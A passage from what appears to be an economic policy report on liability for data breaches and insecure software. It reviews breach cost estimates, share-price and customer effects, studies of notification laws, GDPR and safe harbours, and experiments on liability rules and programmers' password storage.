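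The median describes the typical breach, but a company deciding how much to spend on security needs to know its expected loss, which depends on the mean. With a 10% chance of a breach each year, the expected loss is $17,000 a year using Romanosky's median and $587,000 using the mean. A low median therefore doesn't show that companies have little reason to take care. The overall mean is also a poor guide for any one company, since a small business could not lose $572 million.

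Newer figures vary just as much:

| Source | Losses covered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky (2016) | Publicly known data breaches, 2005–2015 | $170,000 | $5.9m |
| CISA | Insurance claims, smaller organisations | $48,000 | $178,000 |
| CISA | Insurance claims, large organisations | $1m | $5.6m |
| Cyentia Institute (2025) | Publicly known incidents, 2015–2024 | $603,000 | $14m |
| Verizon (2026) | US insurance claims, 2024 | $110,000 | not given |
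| IBM (2026) | Survey of breached organisations | not given | $4.99m |

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on a later version of the database Romanosky used, estimates that the median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and from 0.08% to 0.65% of the company's revenue. The yearly chance of an incident at a typical company rose from 2.5% to 9.3%. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon Business Study Finds Median Breach Costs Have Nearly Doubled Since 2019* (2026) reports a slower rise in Verizon's insurance data, from a median of $61,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024. Verizon's figures are probably lower because insurers see many small incidents that never appear in court records or companies' published accounts.

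IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), produced with the Ponemon Institute, a research company, puts the global average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. The US average was $11.5 million, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Ponemon's averages are high partly because they include lost business. CISA found that removing such costs from the 2017 report cut the US average from $7.35 million to $3.32 million. A few huge breaches don't explain the high averages, because Ponemon has traditionally left out the very largest ones. The organisations that take part are also not a random sample.

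Large losses make up most of the total cost. Companies with revenue of at least $2 billion made 2% of the claims in NetDiligence's 2025 study but accounted for 51% of the cost, according to the law firm MLT Aikins (2025). Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) covers 103 extreme incidents from 2015 to 2019 that together cost $18 billion. Nearly a fifth of that came from NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017.

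Insurers can report opposite trends because so few claims determine the average. Chubb's average US claim from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled to about $4.4 million in 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2026). But Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reported that the severity of its claims fell by more than 50% in the first half of that year. Chubb blamed the rise partly on privacy and breach lawsuits, while Allianz credited the fall to larger companies' spending on security. If Allianz is right, some companies have low losses because they already take considerable care.

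Cyentia finds that the worst 5% of incidents cost more than the company's annual revenue. Many of those companies might be unable to pay any further damages, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

### What happens to share prices

A company's share price can reflect costs of a breach that the company is never billed for. If investors expect the breach to lead to lawsuits or lost customers, the price should fall when they hear about it. But share prices change every day, so researchers have to estimate how the price would have moved without the news.

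An *event study* does this by measuring how a company's shares usually move with the market. The usual formula is *R* = *α* + *βM*, where *R* is the share's daily return and *M* the market's. Researchers estimate *α* and *β* from the months before the breach. If *α* is zero, *β* is 1.2, and the market falls by 1% on the day of the announcement, the formula predicts that the shares will fall by 1.2%. If they fall by 3% instead, the *abnormal return* is −1.8%, or a loss of $180 million for a company worth $10 billion. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days and average the totals across many breaches.

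The effect on share prices seems to depend on what the attackers took. In 2003 Katherine Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou found that shares fell by about 5% on average after breaches of confidential information, but found no significant fall after other security incidents. In *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, Shinichi Kamiya and four co-authors (2021) found a smaller fall, of about 1% over three days, when attackers took consumers' financial information, and little effect from other attacks.

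At a company worth $10 billion, even a 1% fall would cost shareholders $100 million. Cyentia's median loss for companies with revenue above $10 billion is only $2.2 million, mostly in direct costs. Kamiya and colleagues also found that shareholders lost much more than the company's out-of-pocket costs, which they attributed to damaged reputation. Afterwards, the companies tended to strengthen their risk management and cut their chief executives' bonuses. This suggests managers at large consumer companies have reasons to care about security that the settlement figures don't reflect.

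Software developers may face a similar penalty. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal found in 2007 that a developer's shares fell by about 0.6% on average when someone disclosed a flaw in its product, and by more if no patch was available. A developer can suffer this penalty for the flaw itself, even if no customer sues.

It is much harder to establish whether these losses last. CISA concluded from earlier research that share prices seem to return to their previous level, but warned that the studies followed only a few large companies, often without a comparison group. Poor security can also be a sign of poor management, which would lower the share price even without a breach. And a share that typically moves by 2% a day may move by 30% over a year, so a permanent loss of 1% would be almost impossible to detect. The apparent recovery is therefore weak evidence that breaches do no lasting damage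 to share prices.

The short-term effect on share prices is uncertain too. A major attack can move many companies' shares at once, so treating each company as independent evidence makes the results look more precise than they are. When researchers correct for this, the average effect across all kinds of incident can stop being statistically significant. Theft of financial data could still cause a real loss that the average hides because it includes many minor incidents.

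### Whether customers leave

In *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, Schneier reports that Romanosky asked executives how much a breach harmed their company's reputation, and none could offer a reliable way to measure it. A RAND survey published in 2016 by Lillian Ablon, Romanosky and two colleagues asked customers instead. Only 11% of those who remembered receiving a breach notice had stopped dealing with the company, and about 77% were highly satisfied with its response.

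Losing 11% of affected customers could still be expensive. A company that earned $20 a year from each of 10 million affected customers would lose $22 million a year. But people may not do what they say in a survey, and some who leave later return. TalkTalk, a British telecoms company, lost about 100,000 of its roughly 4 million customers, or about 2.5%, in the months after a 2015 attack.

Customers may also change how they buy rather than leave. A 2018 study by Ramkumar Janakiraman and colleagues found that customers of a retailer with several sales channels spent less after a breach, but some moved to channels the breach hadn't affected. Kamiya and colleagues found slower sales growth after the theft of financial information, but mainly at large companies and retailers.

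Lost sales can give a company more reason to take care than the harm alone would justify. If a customer moves to an equally good rival, the company loses a sale but society loses very little. Bishop made the same point about the shops near a closed bridge.

That incentive is much weaker when a breach exposes the data of people who are not the company's customers, as at Maximus and Equifax. Miller cites credit bureaus, data brokers and advertising technology companies as businesses whose breaches mostly hurt other people. He accepts that reputation might be enough to make companies that deal directly with consumers take the right precautions.

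### Two readings of a low cost

Schneier argued that the $200,000 figure leaves out what breaches cost other people, so the low cost to companies is a sign of market failure that governments should correct. Romanosky also saw that companies had a weak incentive to spend more on security, but allowed that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing", in which case governments would not need a policy to make them spend more.

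Miller, writing for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, agrees with Schneier. He thinks companies take too few precautions because a breach often costs them much less than preventing it would. He proposes strict liability for companies that hold consumer data, partly because courts struggle to decide which precautions were reasonable.

Miller's comparison is not enough to show under-investment, because it leaves out the size of the harm to people outside the company. The case for stronger liability requires evidence that this harm is large enough to justify the cost of the neglected precautions.

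Romanosky made a similar objection in *Are Firms and Consumers Investing Enough in Data Security?* (2019), arguing that researchers had made little effort to test whether companies already take appropriate care. But the lack of a test doesn't show that companies do take appropriate care, and Romanosky also acknowledged that executives may not receive an accurate picture of the risk.

### How much outsiders lose

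The most useful figure to have would be the average uncompensated loss per person affected by a breach. In the worked example, the $5 million precaution is worth buying if total losses from a breach exceed about $83 million. The company itself loses $35 million, so an average uncompensated loss of only about $5 for each of the 10 million people affected would justify the precaution. The threshold would differ for other precautions.

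Romanosky argues that the harm is small, based partly on a survey in which only 13% of breach victims had lost money. He also divided an estimated 16.7 million identity fraud victims in 2017 by the 179 million records exposed that year, which gives 9.3%. As he recognised, both numbers are uncertain, and one person may account for several records. Thieves may also use data years after stealing it.

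Even so, the average loss can be significant when only a small share of people lose money. If 13% of people lose about $38.50 each, the average loss across everyone is $5. Banks' losses from refunding fraudulent purchases also count.

The RAND consumer survey suggests a much higher figure. About a third of respondents said their breach had cost them nothing, and the median estimate among the rest was $500, including inconvenience. At least a third of all respondents therefore put their cost at $500 or more, which implies an average of at least about $170. This is probably too high for a typical breach, because people who suffered more are more likely to remember the notice, and inconvenience is hard to price. But the precaution in the example would be worthwhile even if the estimate were 30 times too high.

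Neither survey shows what would have happened without the breach. A better study would compare affected people with similar people whose data stayed safe and follow both groups for several years. This is difficult because so many Americans have had their data stolen more than once.

Researchers have come closer to measuring cause and effect when attacks interrupt a service. *Hacked to Pieces?*, by Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay (2023), compared changes at US hospitals after ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up computer systems and demand payment, with changes at hospitals that hadn't been attacked. It estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. At $10 million per life, close to the value US agencies use when weighing safety rules, those deaths represent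 a loss of $420 million to $670 million, not counting other patients or injuries.

Estimates for the whole economy are less useful. CISA found estimates of annual US losses ranging from under $1 billion to $242 billion, with a few much higher, and judged them too inconsistent to serve as a baseline for cost-benefit analysis. The estimates also tend to combine companies' own losses with losses to others, and only the losses to others are an externality.

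Even a reliable estimate of the harm would not show which precautions prevent it. Romanosky wrote in 2019 that the security field had not identified which controls work best, and that insurers, who had the best chance of finding out, did not yet know either.

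## What companies did when the law raised the stakes

Advocates of stronger liability predict that if breaches cost companies more, companies will spend more on security and spend it well. Lawmakers have raised the cost of a breach several times since 2003, and researchers have studied how companies responded. Some measured whether security budgets grew, some measured whether companies adopted particular precautions, such as encryption, and some measured whether breaches and the resulting harm became less common. These measures are easy to confuse, but a company can spend more without adopting a useful precaution, or adopt a precaution that prevents nothing.

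Almost all of these studies concern organisations that hold data, such as shops and hospitals, rather than software developers.

### Comparing places with and without a new law

A security law may prevent breaches even if their number rises after it passes. Suppose breaches rise from 50 to 60 a year in a state with the law, and from 50 to 70 in a similar state without it. The law may have prevented 10 breaches a year. Economists call this comparison *difference-in-differences*. It accounts for lasting differences between the two states and for anything that affects both equally, such as a new kind of attack.

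The method assumes that both states would have followed the same trend without the law. That would be wrong if states passed laws because identity theft was already getting worse there. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) checked for this in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* and found that states with more identity theft did not pass breach notification laws any sooner. Chance also played a large part in the passage of California's law, which was the first. While the bill was before the legislature, hackers broke into a state data centre that held legislators' own details, and its managers waited two months to tell them. The bill then passed with no votes against it.

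A law can also affect companies in other states. Notification laws protect a state's residents wherever the company is based, so a national retailer had to follow California's law from the start. If companies in the comparison group respond too, a study will understate the law's effect.

The most serious problem is that notification laws create the records that researchers count. A state may appear to have more breaches after passing such a law because companies have stopped hiding them. For this reason, Romanosky and his co-authors studied identity theft instead of breaches.

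### Laws that made companies report breaches

California's law took effect in July 2003 and required companies to tell residents when someone had gained access to their personal data. Every other state had a similar law by 2018. In Shavell's terms, these laws raise the chance that a company pays for the harm it causes, since people rarely sue over a breach they don't know about. They also make the company pay for letters and call centres.

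*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, a 2024 paper on disclosure laws, describes fear of losing customers as the main way these laws are supposed to work. The evidence that customers leave after a breach is mixed, so the laws probably raised the stakes only modestly. Penalties for failing to notify people were also modest, and by 2009 the maximum was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida.

### Security budgets and cash

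Companies seem to have spent more on cybersecurity after states passed notification laws. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that they became more likely to increase their investment and that their cost of equity, the return shareholders demand for the risk of owning the shares, fell. It fell less at companies that had already been managing their cyber risk.

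If the extra security caused that fall, managers had been neglecting precautions that were worthwhile for their own shareholders. The simple economic model rules out such neglect. But investors may also have demanded a lower return because they expected to hear about breaches sooner.

Companies also prepared to pay for breaches. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that they held more cash after the laws passed. Cash helps a company survive a breach and pay its victims, which eases the judgment-proof problem a little, but it doesn't prevent breaches.

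### Software updates

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, measured how up to date companies kept their web server software. A web server is the program that sends a website's pages to visitors, and old versions often contain flaws that attackers know about. Most web servers also disclose their version number. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, had saved these numbers, so Murciano-Goroff could work out how old each company's software was in a given month.

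The full dataset covers 213,810 US companies, but the main comparison uses about 14,000 to 15,000 websites running Apache, a free web server that did not update itself. To limit spillovers, it includes only businesses with mostly local customers, such as restaurants and nursing homes, and leaves out the states bordering California. After California passed its law, companies based there used software that was 1.7% to 2.7% newer than it would otherwise have been. The software was 19 months old on average, so the lower figure is about ten days. At companies with more than 250 employees, the software was about 7% to 8% newer. The study found no detectable effect among users of Microsoft's web server, but that server's responses showed only its major version, so smaller updates didn't show up in the data.

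Making software ten days newer does little to reduce the risk of a breach. In Murciano-Goroff's data for 2005 to 2018, software 2.7 times as old was associated with about 19% higher odds of a publicised hack. If the software's age caused that difference, making software 1.7% to 2.7% newer would cut the odds by less than half a percent. The benefit could be larger if companies that updated their web servers also took better care of systems that outsiders could not see.

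### Identity theft

In their published paper, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimate that notification laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. They used identity theft complaints to the FTC from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009, and controlled for income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. The estimate in an earlier version was 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%.

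The complaints covered identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets, although the paper describes the drop as a fall in theft caused by breaches. The paper cites an estimate that companies' breaches caused at most 35% of the cases with a known source. If that share applied to all the complaints, a 6% fall in the total would mean the laws had prevented about a sixth of the thefts caused by breaches.

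It is unclear how much of the fall in identity theft came from better security, because identity theft would also fall if people who received a notice closed accounts or froze their credit. Not many people seem to have done so, though. Fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint accepted free credit monitoring, and in a separate survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored their breach notices.

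The improvement may not have lasted either. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also found that identity theft fell from 2005 to 2010, but they found no significant change over the full period from 2005 to 2019. Kesari (2024) examined differences between the laws, such as whether companies must also notify a regulator. According to Vaaler and Greenwood, an earlier version of that work found that identity theft fell after some laws and rose after others.

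### Breach counts

Vaaler and Greenwood also examined breaches directly, using a public database of more than 9,000 incidents. They compared the 50 states and the District of Columbia over 15 years and found no significant change in the number of breaches or the number of records exposed. The result was the same for attacks by outsiders and for employees' mistakes. It also held when they left out breaches whose records in the database came from state attorneys general, which should reduce the reporting problem.

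Their description of this as a precise estimate of no effect seems too strong. Their central estimate is that the laws reduced the number of breaches by about 4%, but its standard error implies a 95% range from about 24% fewer to 21% more. The range for exposed records is far wider, from a fall of about 70% to a more than fourfold rise. The results are evidence against a dramatic improvement, but the study could easily have missed a useful one of 10% or 15%.

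*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reached the opposite conclusion by following individual companies instead of state totals. Companies had significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect, especially if they relied heavily on sensitive customer data. They were also more likely to appoint executives with IT backgrounds and to fix weaknesses in their computer controls. This evidence reflects the decisions the laws were meant to change more directly than state totals do. State totals are also less precise, because the database can assign all the records from a national breach to the state where the company is based.

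Some notification laws also let people sue. Vaaler and Greenwood found no clear effect of these laws on breaches, and Romanosky and his co-authors found that stricter laws, including those with a right to sue, did not reduce identity theft any further. This is weak evidence against liability for poor security, because the lawsuits Vaaler and Greenwood considered were about late notification, and a company with poor security could avoid them by notifying people on time.

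### Encryption at hospitals

Many notification laws include a safe harbour for a single precaution, encryption. They excuse a company from telling people about a breach if the stolen data was scrambled so that only someone with a key can read it. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied how this exemption affected 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008.

In states that exempted all encrypted data from notification, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% before the law to 52% afterwards. In states with a notification law but no such blanket exemption, it rose only from 50% to 54%. After controlling for other differences, Miller and Tucker estimated that the exemption increased adoption by about 11 percentage points. In states whose laws did not apply to hospitals, encryption increased by a similar amount with or without the exemption, which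 supports their view that the exemption caused the larger increase among hospitals the laws covered.

But hospitals that adopted encryption did not have fewer publicised breaches. On average, 1.9% of hospitals had one each year. In a simple comparison, encryption was associated with a 0.4 percentage point increase in that risk. When Miller and Tucker used the exemptions to isolate encryption that the law had encouraged, the increase was 1.5 percentage points.

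A possible explanation is that encryption makes hospitals and their staff less careful. It was linked to more cases of lost equipment and employee fraud, but not clearly to more theft. Staff may take less care of a laptop if they believe nobody else can read it, and a hospital that has bought encryption may neglect to control which employees can see patients' records, even though encryption cannot stop an employee who has the key. Encryption also failed when a thief took a laptop with data on 28,400 patients from a nurse's car in Detroit, because the nurse had kept the username and password with it.

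The effect on adoption is more convincing than the increase in breaches. About half the hospitals used encryption, so if it added 1.5 points to their risk, it would have caused around 40% of all publicised breaches, which is hard to believe. The study also counted breaches rather than harm, and a lost laptop does much less damage if nobody can read what is on it. Still, hospitals adopted the precaution that the law rewarded and showed no sign of getting better at preventing breaches, so a legislature that offers a safe harbour for one control needs to choose it well.

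### Hospitals after a breach

A breach raises the stakes for the organisation that suffers it, even if the law stays the same. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022), a paper on hiring after breaches, cites evidence that companies make most of their security investments after something has gone wrong, even though preventive spending is cheaper and more effective.

New security measures can also do harm. In 2019 Sung Choi, Eric Johnson and Christoph Lehmann compared about 3,000 US hospitals, some of which had suffered breaches. In the three years after a breach, patients with suspected heart attacks waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, and up to 36 more of every 10,000 heart attack patients died within 30 days.

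The researchers suspected that extra logins and other new procedures had slowed staff down. They did not observe what each hospital had changed, so the cause could have been something else, such as general disruption after the breach. If they are right, security precautions at hospitals can lead to some patients' deaths, and a rule that considered only data security could push hospitals to take too many precautions.

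### California's statutory damages

Since January 2020, Californians whose data is stolen from a business with inadequate security have been able to claim $100 to $750 each per incident, or their actual loss if that is greater. Jones Day's *Companies Face Steep Litigation Risks Under California's New Privacy Law* (2020) warned businesses that the law did not expressly require people to show that the breach caused a loss. The lack of such a requirement removes much of the difficulty of tracing fraud to one company. In 2023 the state extended the right to sue to cover thefts of email addresses together with passwords, according to BCLP's *The Expanded Private Right of Action under the CPRA*. Kibby's *Security breach litigation* describes California's law as the only comprehensive state privacy law that lets people sue.

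In theory, this is a large change. Suppose that 1 million of the 10 million people in the worked example live in California. If the company lost in court, it would owe them at least $100 million, which is more than the $83 million needed to make the $5 million precaution worth buying. But if the company expected to settle their claims for a tenth of that $100 million, a breach would cost it about $45 million instead of $35 million, and it would still decline the precaution.

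The law has clearly affected some payments. In the T-Mobile settlement, people could choose a flat payment of about $25, or $100 if they lived in California. There is much less evidence on whether the law led companies to improve their security, and that evidence would be hard to produce. Nearly every large US company holds data on Californians, so few companies could serve as a comparison group. The law also took effect just before the pandemic sent millions of people to work from home, which changed how companies used their computers and how criminals attacked them.

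California's right to sue does not cover properly encrypted data, an exception similar to the hospital exemptions. It may therefore encourage companies to adopt encryption more than other precautions.

### European fines

The GDPR took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also requires organisations to report most breaches to a regulator within 72 hours. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) says one reason for the reporting rule is to improve security, since organisations will want to avoid bad publicity from a breach.

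Some fines have been much larger per person than American settlements, but they vary widely. In 2020 the UK regulator, applying the GDPR, fined British Airways £20 million for a breach affecting about 430,000 people, or about £46 each. It had originally proposed £183 million. The same year it fined the hotel company Marriott £18.4 million for a breach involving 339 million guest records, or about 5p per record. A company trying to predict its own fine would learn little from these cases, and many breaches lead to no fine.

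Evidence that the GDPR reduced breaches is weak. In a 2019 survey by Cisco, which sells security products, 74% of the companies that considered themselves ready for the GDPR reported a breach in the previous year, compared with 89% of the least prepared. The better-prepared companies may have had better security anyway. The GDPR also took effect across the EU on the same day, so researchers cannot compare early and late adopters as they did with American states.

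There is better evidence that European companies kept less data. In 2024 Mert Demirer and three colleagues compared EU and US customers of a large cloud computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable US companies. Shavell's model predicts this kind of response when holding data becomes more expensive, and storing less data limits what a breach can expose. But the GDPR also restricts how companies may collect and use data, so fines for poor security may explain only a small part of the fall. Some of the deleted data was presumably also useful.

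### State safe harbours for good security

In 2018, Ohio chose to reward good security rather than raise the penalty for poor security. Its law gives companies a defence against negligence and similar claims over a breach if they reasonably followed a recognised security framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Utah, Iowa and others passed similar laws. Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages, and Texas adopted a version for small businesses in 2025.

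These safe harbours reward a whole security programme, so they are less likely than the encryption exemptions to push companies towards a single control. A company might still concentrate on documents that would impress a court. Evidence on the safe harbours' effects is scarce, and few breach cases go far enough for a court to decide whether a company complied.

A safe harbour would probably have only a small effect where liability is already low, because it offers little reward. In CISA's data on insurance claims from smaller organisations, eliminating all liability costs would save about $21,000 per incident, or 12% of the average cost. For an organisation with a 10% chance of an incident each year, that is worth about $2,100 a year, which would not pay for much of a security programme. The protection could be worth far more to a large company that expected a class action.

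### What is known about developers

No legal change comparable to the notification laws has applied to software developers for long enough to study, and the EU's new product liability rules are too recent to show any effect.

The closest evidence concerns the effect of publicity rather than law. In 2010 Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang studied how quickly developers released patches after learning of flaws in their products. Once a flaw became public, a developer was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Developers can evidently work faster when delay hurts them more.

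Publishing a flaw also helps attackers, so a faster patch does not necessarily leave customers safer. The study measured repair after release, and Lam's model suggests that a fully liable developer would already do too much of this. The study does not show whether developers would write more secure programs in the first place.

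## Controlled experiments on liability and secure coding

Studies of new laws cannot show exactly how much care a company took or what it would have done under a different rule. Researchers can observe both in an experiment. Economists have asked volunteers to spend money on avoiding accidents under different liability rules. Computer scientists have asked programmers to write code with and without a reward for making it secure or an instruction to do so.

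### Strict liability and negligence in the laboratory

In a typical liability experiment, a volunteer can spend money to reduce the chance of an accident. If an accident happens, the liability rule determines whether the volunteer has to pay for it. Volunteers take home what they have left, so precautions and any accidents they are liable for cost them real money.

In Shavell's simplest model, strict liability and negligence lead to the same level of care. But in Kornhauser and Schotter's *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (1990), volunteers spent too much on care at first and too little later under strict liability, and stayed closer to the best amount under negligence, according to McAdams's (1998) review of experiments on law. One likely reason is that under negligence they owed nothing if they met a set standard, while under strict liability they had to work out the best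 amount themselves. Real negligence law is rarely so clear, because a developer may not learn what a court considers reasonable until after a breach. A safe harbour with a specific standard would be closer to the negligence rule in the experiment.

In a 1992 follow-up, both the injurer and the victim could take care. Behaviour mostly matched the theory, but the negligence rule worked better when careless victims also had to bear their own losses. This gives some support to rules that hold customers responsible for installing patches.

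*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) simplified the choice and added a real victim. It paired 180 students in Jena, Germany, and in each round one of the pair could pay 1 token to cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. An accident cost the other student 30 tokens in some sessions and 50 in others. Students bought the precaution 50% of the time without liability, 66% under strict liability and 70% under negligence. The difference between the two liability rules was not statistically significant. Students who cared only about their own money would never have bought the precaution without liability and would always have bought it under either rule.

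Liability therefore increased care by much less than the theory predicted, but it also gave the students only a weak incentive to take care. With 30 tokens at stake, the precaution saved a strictly liable student an average of 1.2 tokens and cost 1. Six tokens were worth a euro, so a student who skipped the precaution lost only about three cents on average. A company might respond quite differently to a precaution that saved it several times the cost.

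Students who described themselves as more selfish took less care when there was no liability, but this pattern disappeared under both liability rules. If companies behave more like the selfish students, liability could affect them more than it affected the average student.

### When injurers cannot pay in full

The students had at most 40 tokens, so they could never fully compensate a victim who lost 50. Being unable to pay in full made no significant difference to their care. Under strict liability, they bought the precaution 64% of the time when they couldn't pay in full and 68% when they could. Under negligence, the figures were 72% and 69%.

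This result is consistent with Shavell's judgment-proof problem. The precaution cost one token and cut the risk by four percentage points, so under strict liability it was worth buying for anyone with more than 25 tokens to lose. The students always had at least 35, so the theory also predicted no difference. The result suggests that a company may still take care if it can pay for most of the harm, but it does not show what a company with very few assets would do.

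### Too much care

Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020), in *Fines versus Damages*, gave volunteers a wider choice of how much care to take. Half of their 308 participants, mostly students in Bonn, could spend up to 240 points to reduce the chance of an accident from 100% to as low as 20%. An accident cost another participant 300 points. Depending on the rule, the injurer then paid nothing, paid the victim 270 points in damages, or paid a fine of 270 points that went to charity.

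| Experiment and rule | Best for the injurer's own payoff | Lowest total cost | Average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues: no liability | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Negligence | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Baumann and colleagues: no liability | 0 points | about 60 points | 49 points |
| Fine | 45 points | about 60 points | 99 points |
| Damages | 45 points | about 60 points | 125 points |

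Without liability, about a third of injurers spent nothing on care, which made an accident certain, even though the average of 49 points looks close to the best amount. When injurers owed damages, only 8% spent nothing. Many of the others spent too much, but that wasted fewer points than spending nothing. Care and expected harm together came to 300 points for an injurer who spent nothing, about 250 for one who spent 125, and 240 for one who spent the best amount.

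Injurers spent about a quarter more when they faced damages than when they faced a fine of the same size. Participants also rated paying damages much more morally appropriate than paying a fine. If companies reacted the same way, the EU's product liability rules might influence them more than an equally large fine under the Cyber Resilience Act. But other experiments have found no significant difference between compensation and a payment that the victim doesn't receive, and in one experiment about lying, a fine seemed to deter people more.

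Liability may also change behaviour even when taking care costs people more than it saves them. *Law and Norms*, an experiment by Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, found that volunteers gave more weight to strangers' losses under a liability rule, even when the rule was too weak to deter them financially. If developers respond the same way, small settlements might improve security more than their financial cost alone would.

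Sharing liability can weaken it. Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021), in *Incentivized Torts*, tested group liability on more than 200 volunteers. They found that people could be just as likely to cause harm under group liability as under no liability, and that group liability could encourage them to act with as many others as possible. Liability could be similarly diluted in the MOVEit litigation, which has hundreds of defendants, although those companies did not choose to be sued together.

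### From volunteers to companies

These experiments leave out much of what makes real liability weak. Volunteers usually knew the exact chance of an accident, and the rules applied automatically, without lawyers or problems of standing and proof. The stakes were also small, with average earnings of about €9 in Jena and €14 in Bonn.

Guerra and Parisi (2024), in *Are Individual Care Investments Affected by Past Accident Experiences?*, analysed the choices of 200 students in Valencia and found that earlier accidents did not significantly change how much care they took. Experience may matter more outside the laboratory, since companies seem to invest in security mainly after a breach. The students knew the risk, so they learned nothing new from an accident, but a company may learn from a breach that its security is worse than it thought. Students who had previously been potential victims did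 take more care as injurers. Managers whose own data has leaked might also take more care, but nobody has tested this.

In the laboratory, the person who chooses the precaution also pays for the accident. In a software company, a programmer may decide how to store a password, but shareholders bear the cost of liability. The volunteers also knew exactly which precaution to buy and how well it worked, which a programmer may not know.

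### Programmers who were not asked for security

A well-designed program stores a *hash* of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the result of a calculation that is very hard to reverse. The program also adds a random value, called a *salt*, to each password before hashing it, so that identical passwords produce different hashes. If a thief copies the database, good hashing makes most of the passwords much harder to recover.

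*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) studied 20 computer science students, and a second study brought the total to 40. The students had to write the registration process for a university social network. None of the 20 who weren't told to store passwords securely did so. Of the 20 who were told, 12 achieved some level of security, all by copying and pasting code.

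Many of the students who failed said they would have done better for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested this by posing as a start-up and hiring 43 freelancers for a similar job. They offered €100 or €200 and asked only some of them to store passwords securely. The table shows how many first submissions were secure, excluding one freelancer who suspected the job was a study.

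| | Offered €100 | Offered €200 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for security | 5 of 9 | 8 of 12 |
| Not asked | 1 of 11 | 3 of 10 |

Asking for security raised the share of secure submissions from 19% to 62%. Doubling the pay raised it from 30% to 50%, but with so few freelancers, that difference could easily be due to chance. Freelancers earned the same fee whether or not their code was secure, so the experiment did not test liability, which would make insecure code more expensive.

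Pay did affect whether freelancers took the job. When the offer mentioned security, 11 of 31 accepted it at €100 and 14 of 20 at €200. They seem to have treated security as extra work that deserved extra money. Because acceptance varied with the offer, the freelancers in the four groups may have differed from the start, even though the researchers assigned the offers at random.

When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked for secure storage. The 18 freelancers who received this request took a median of about three hours to respond. One took ten minutes, calling the task "a piece of cake". Twelve switched to hashing, but eight of those scored only 1 or 2 out of 7 for security, mostly because they used weak or outdated methods.

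By the end, 14 of the 43 freelancers were still not storing passwords securely, and only 12 scored 5 or more. Eight had used Base64, which rewrites text in different characters that anyone can convert back in seconds, though one of the eight thought the result was "very tough to decrypt".

### Rewards for secure code

*Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) tested a direct reward for security. Over a semester, 84 students at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria worked in 14 teams to build multiplayer Android games. Eight teams could earn bonus marks by reducing the problems that automatic security scanners found in their code, and the other six could earn them by improving its general quality. The bonus could raise a student's grade by one full step. Both groups saw their security scans, so the difference between them should have come from the reward rather than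 from better information.

The teams rewarded for security had a median of 5 problems per 100 lines of code, compared with 8 for the others. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but not after the researchers accounted for whether the code ran on the phone or on the server.

The difference was already present after the first stage of the project, which carried no bonus, and it did not clearly grow afterwards. Students knew about the bonus from the start, so it may have influenced them early. But three of the four instructors taught only one of the two groups, so differences in teaching could also explain the result.

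The students' bonus depended on the number of problems per line of code at the end of a stage, divided by the number at the end of the previous stage. A lower ratio was better. For server code, the average ratio was 4.9 in the teams rewarded for security and 2.7 in the others, a difference that was not significant. Rass and colleagues interpret the higher figure as a sign of greater effort, but under their formula it means the code got worse faster, though perhaps from a better starting point. One of the scanners also checks general code quality, so fewer reported problems do not necessarily mean fewer ways for an attacker to get in.

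A company facing liability would also have to decide whom to reward. *Incentive-Based Software Security* (Rass and Pinzger, 2023) proposed paying programmers according to the *Shapley value*, the average amount each person adds across every order in which the team could form. Suppose Ana would complete 4 security tasks alone, Ben 2 alone, and the two of them 10 together. Ana adds 4 if she joins first and 8 if she joins second, so she gets credit for the average, 6, and Ben gets credit for the other 4. The 2026 experiment rewarded everyone on a team equally, partly because records of code changes don't reliably show who fixed a problem.

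### Motive and knowledge

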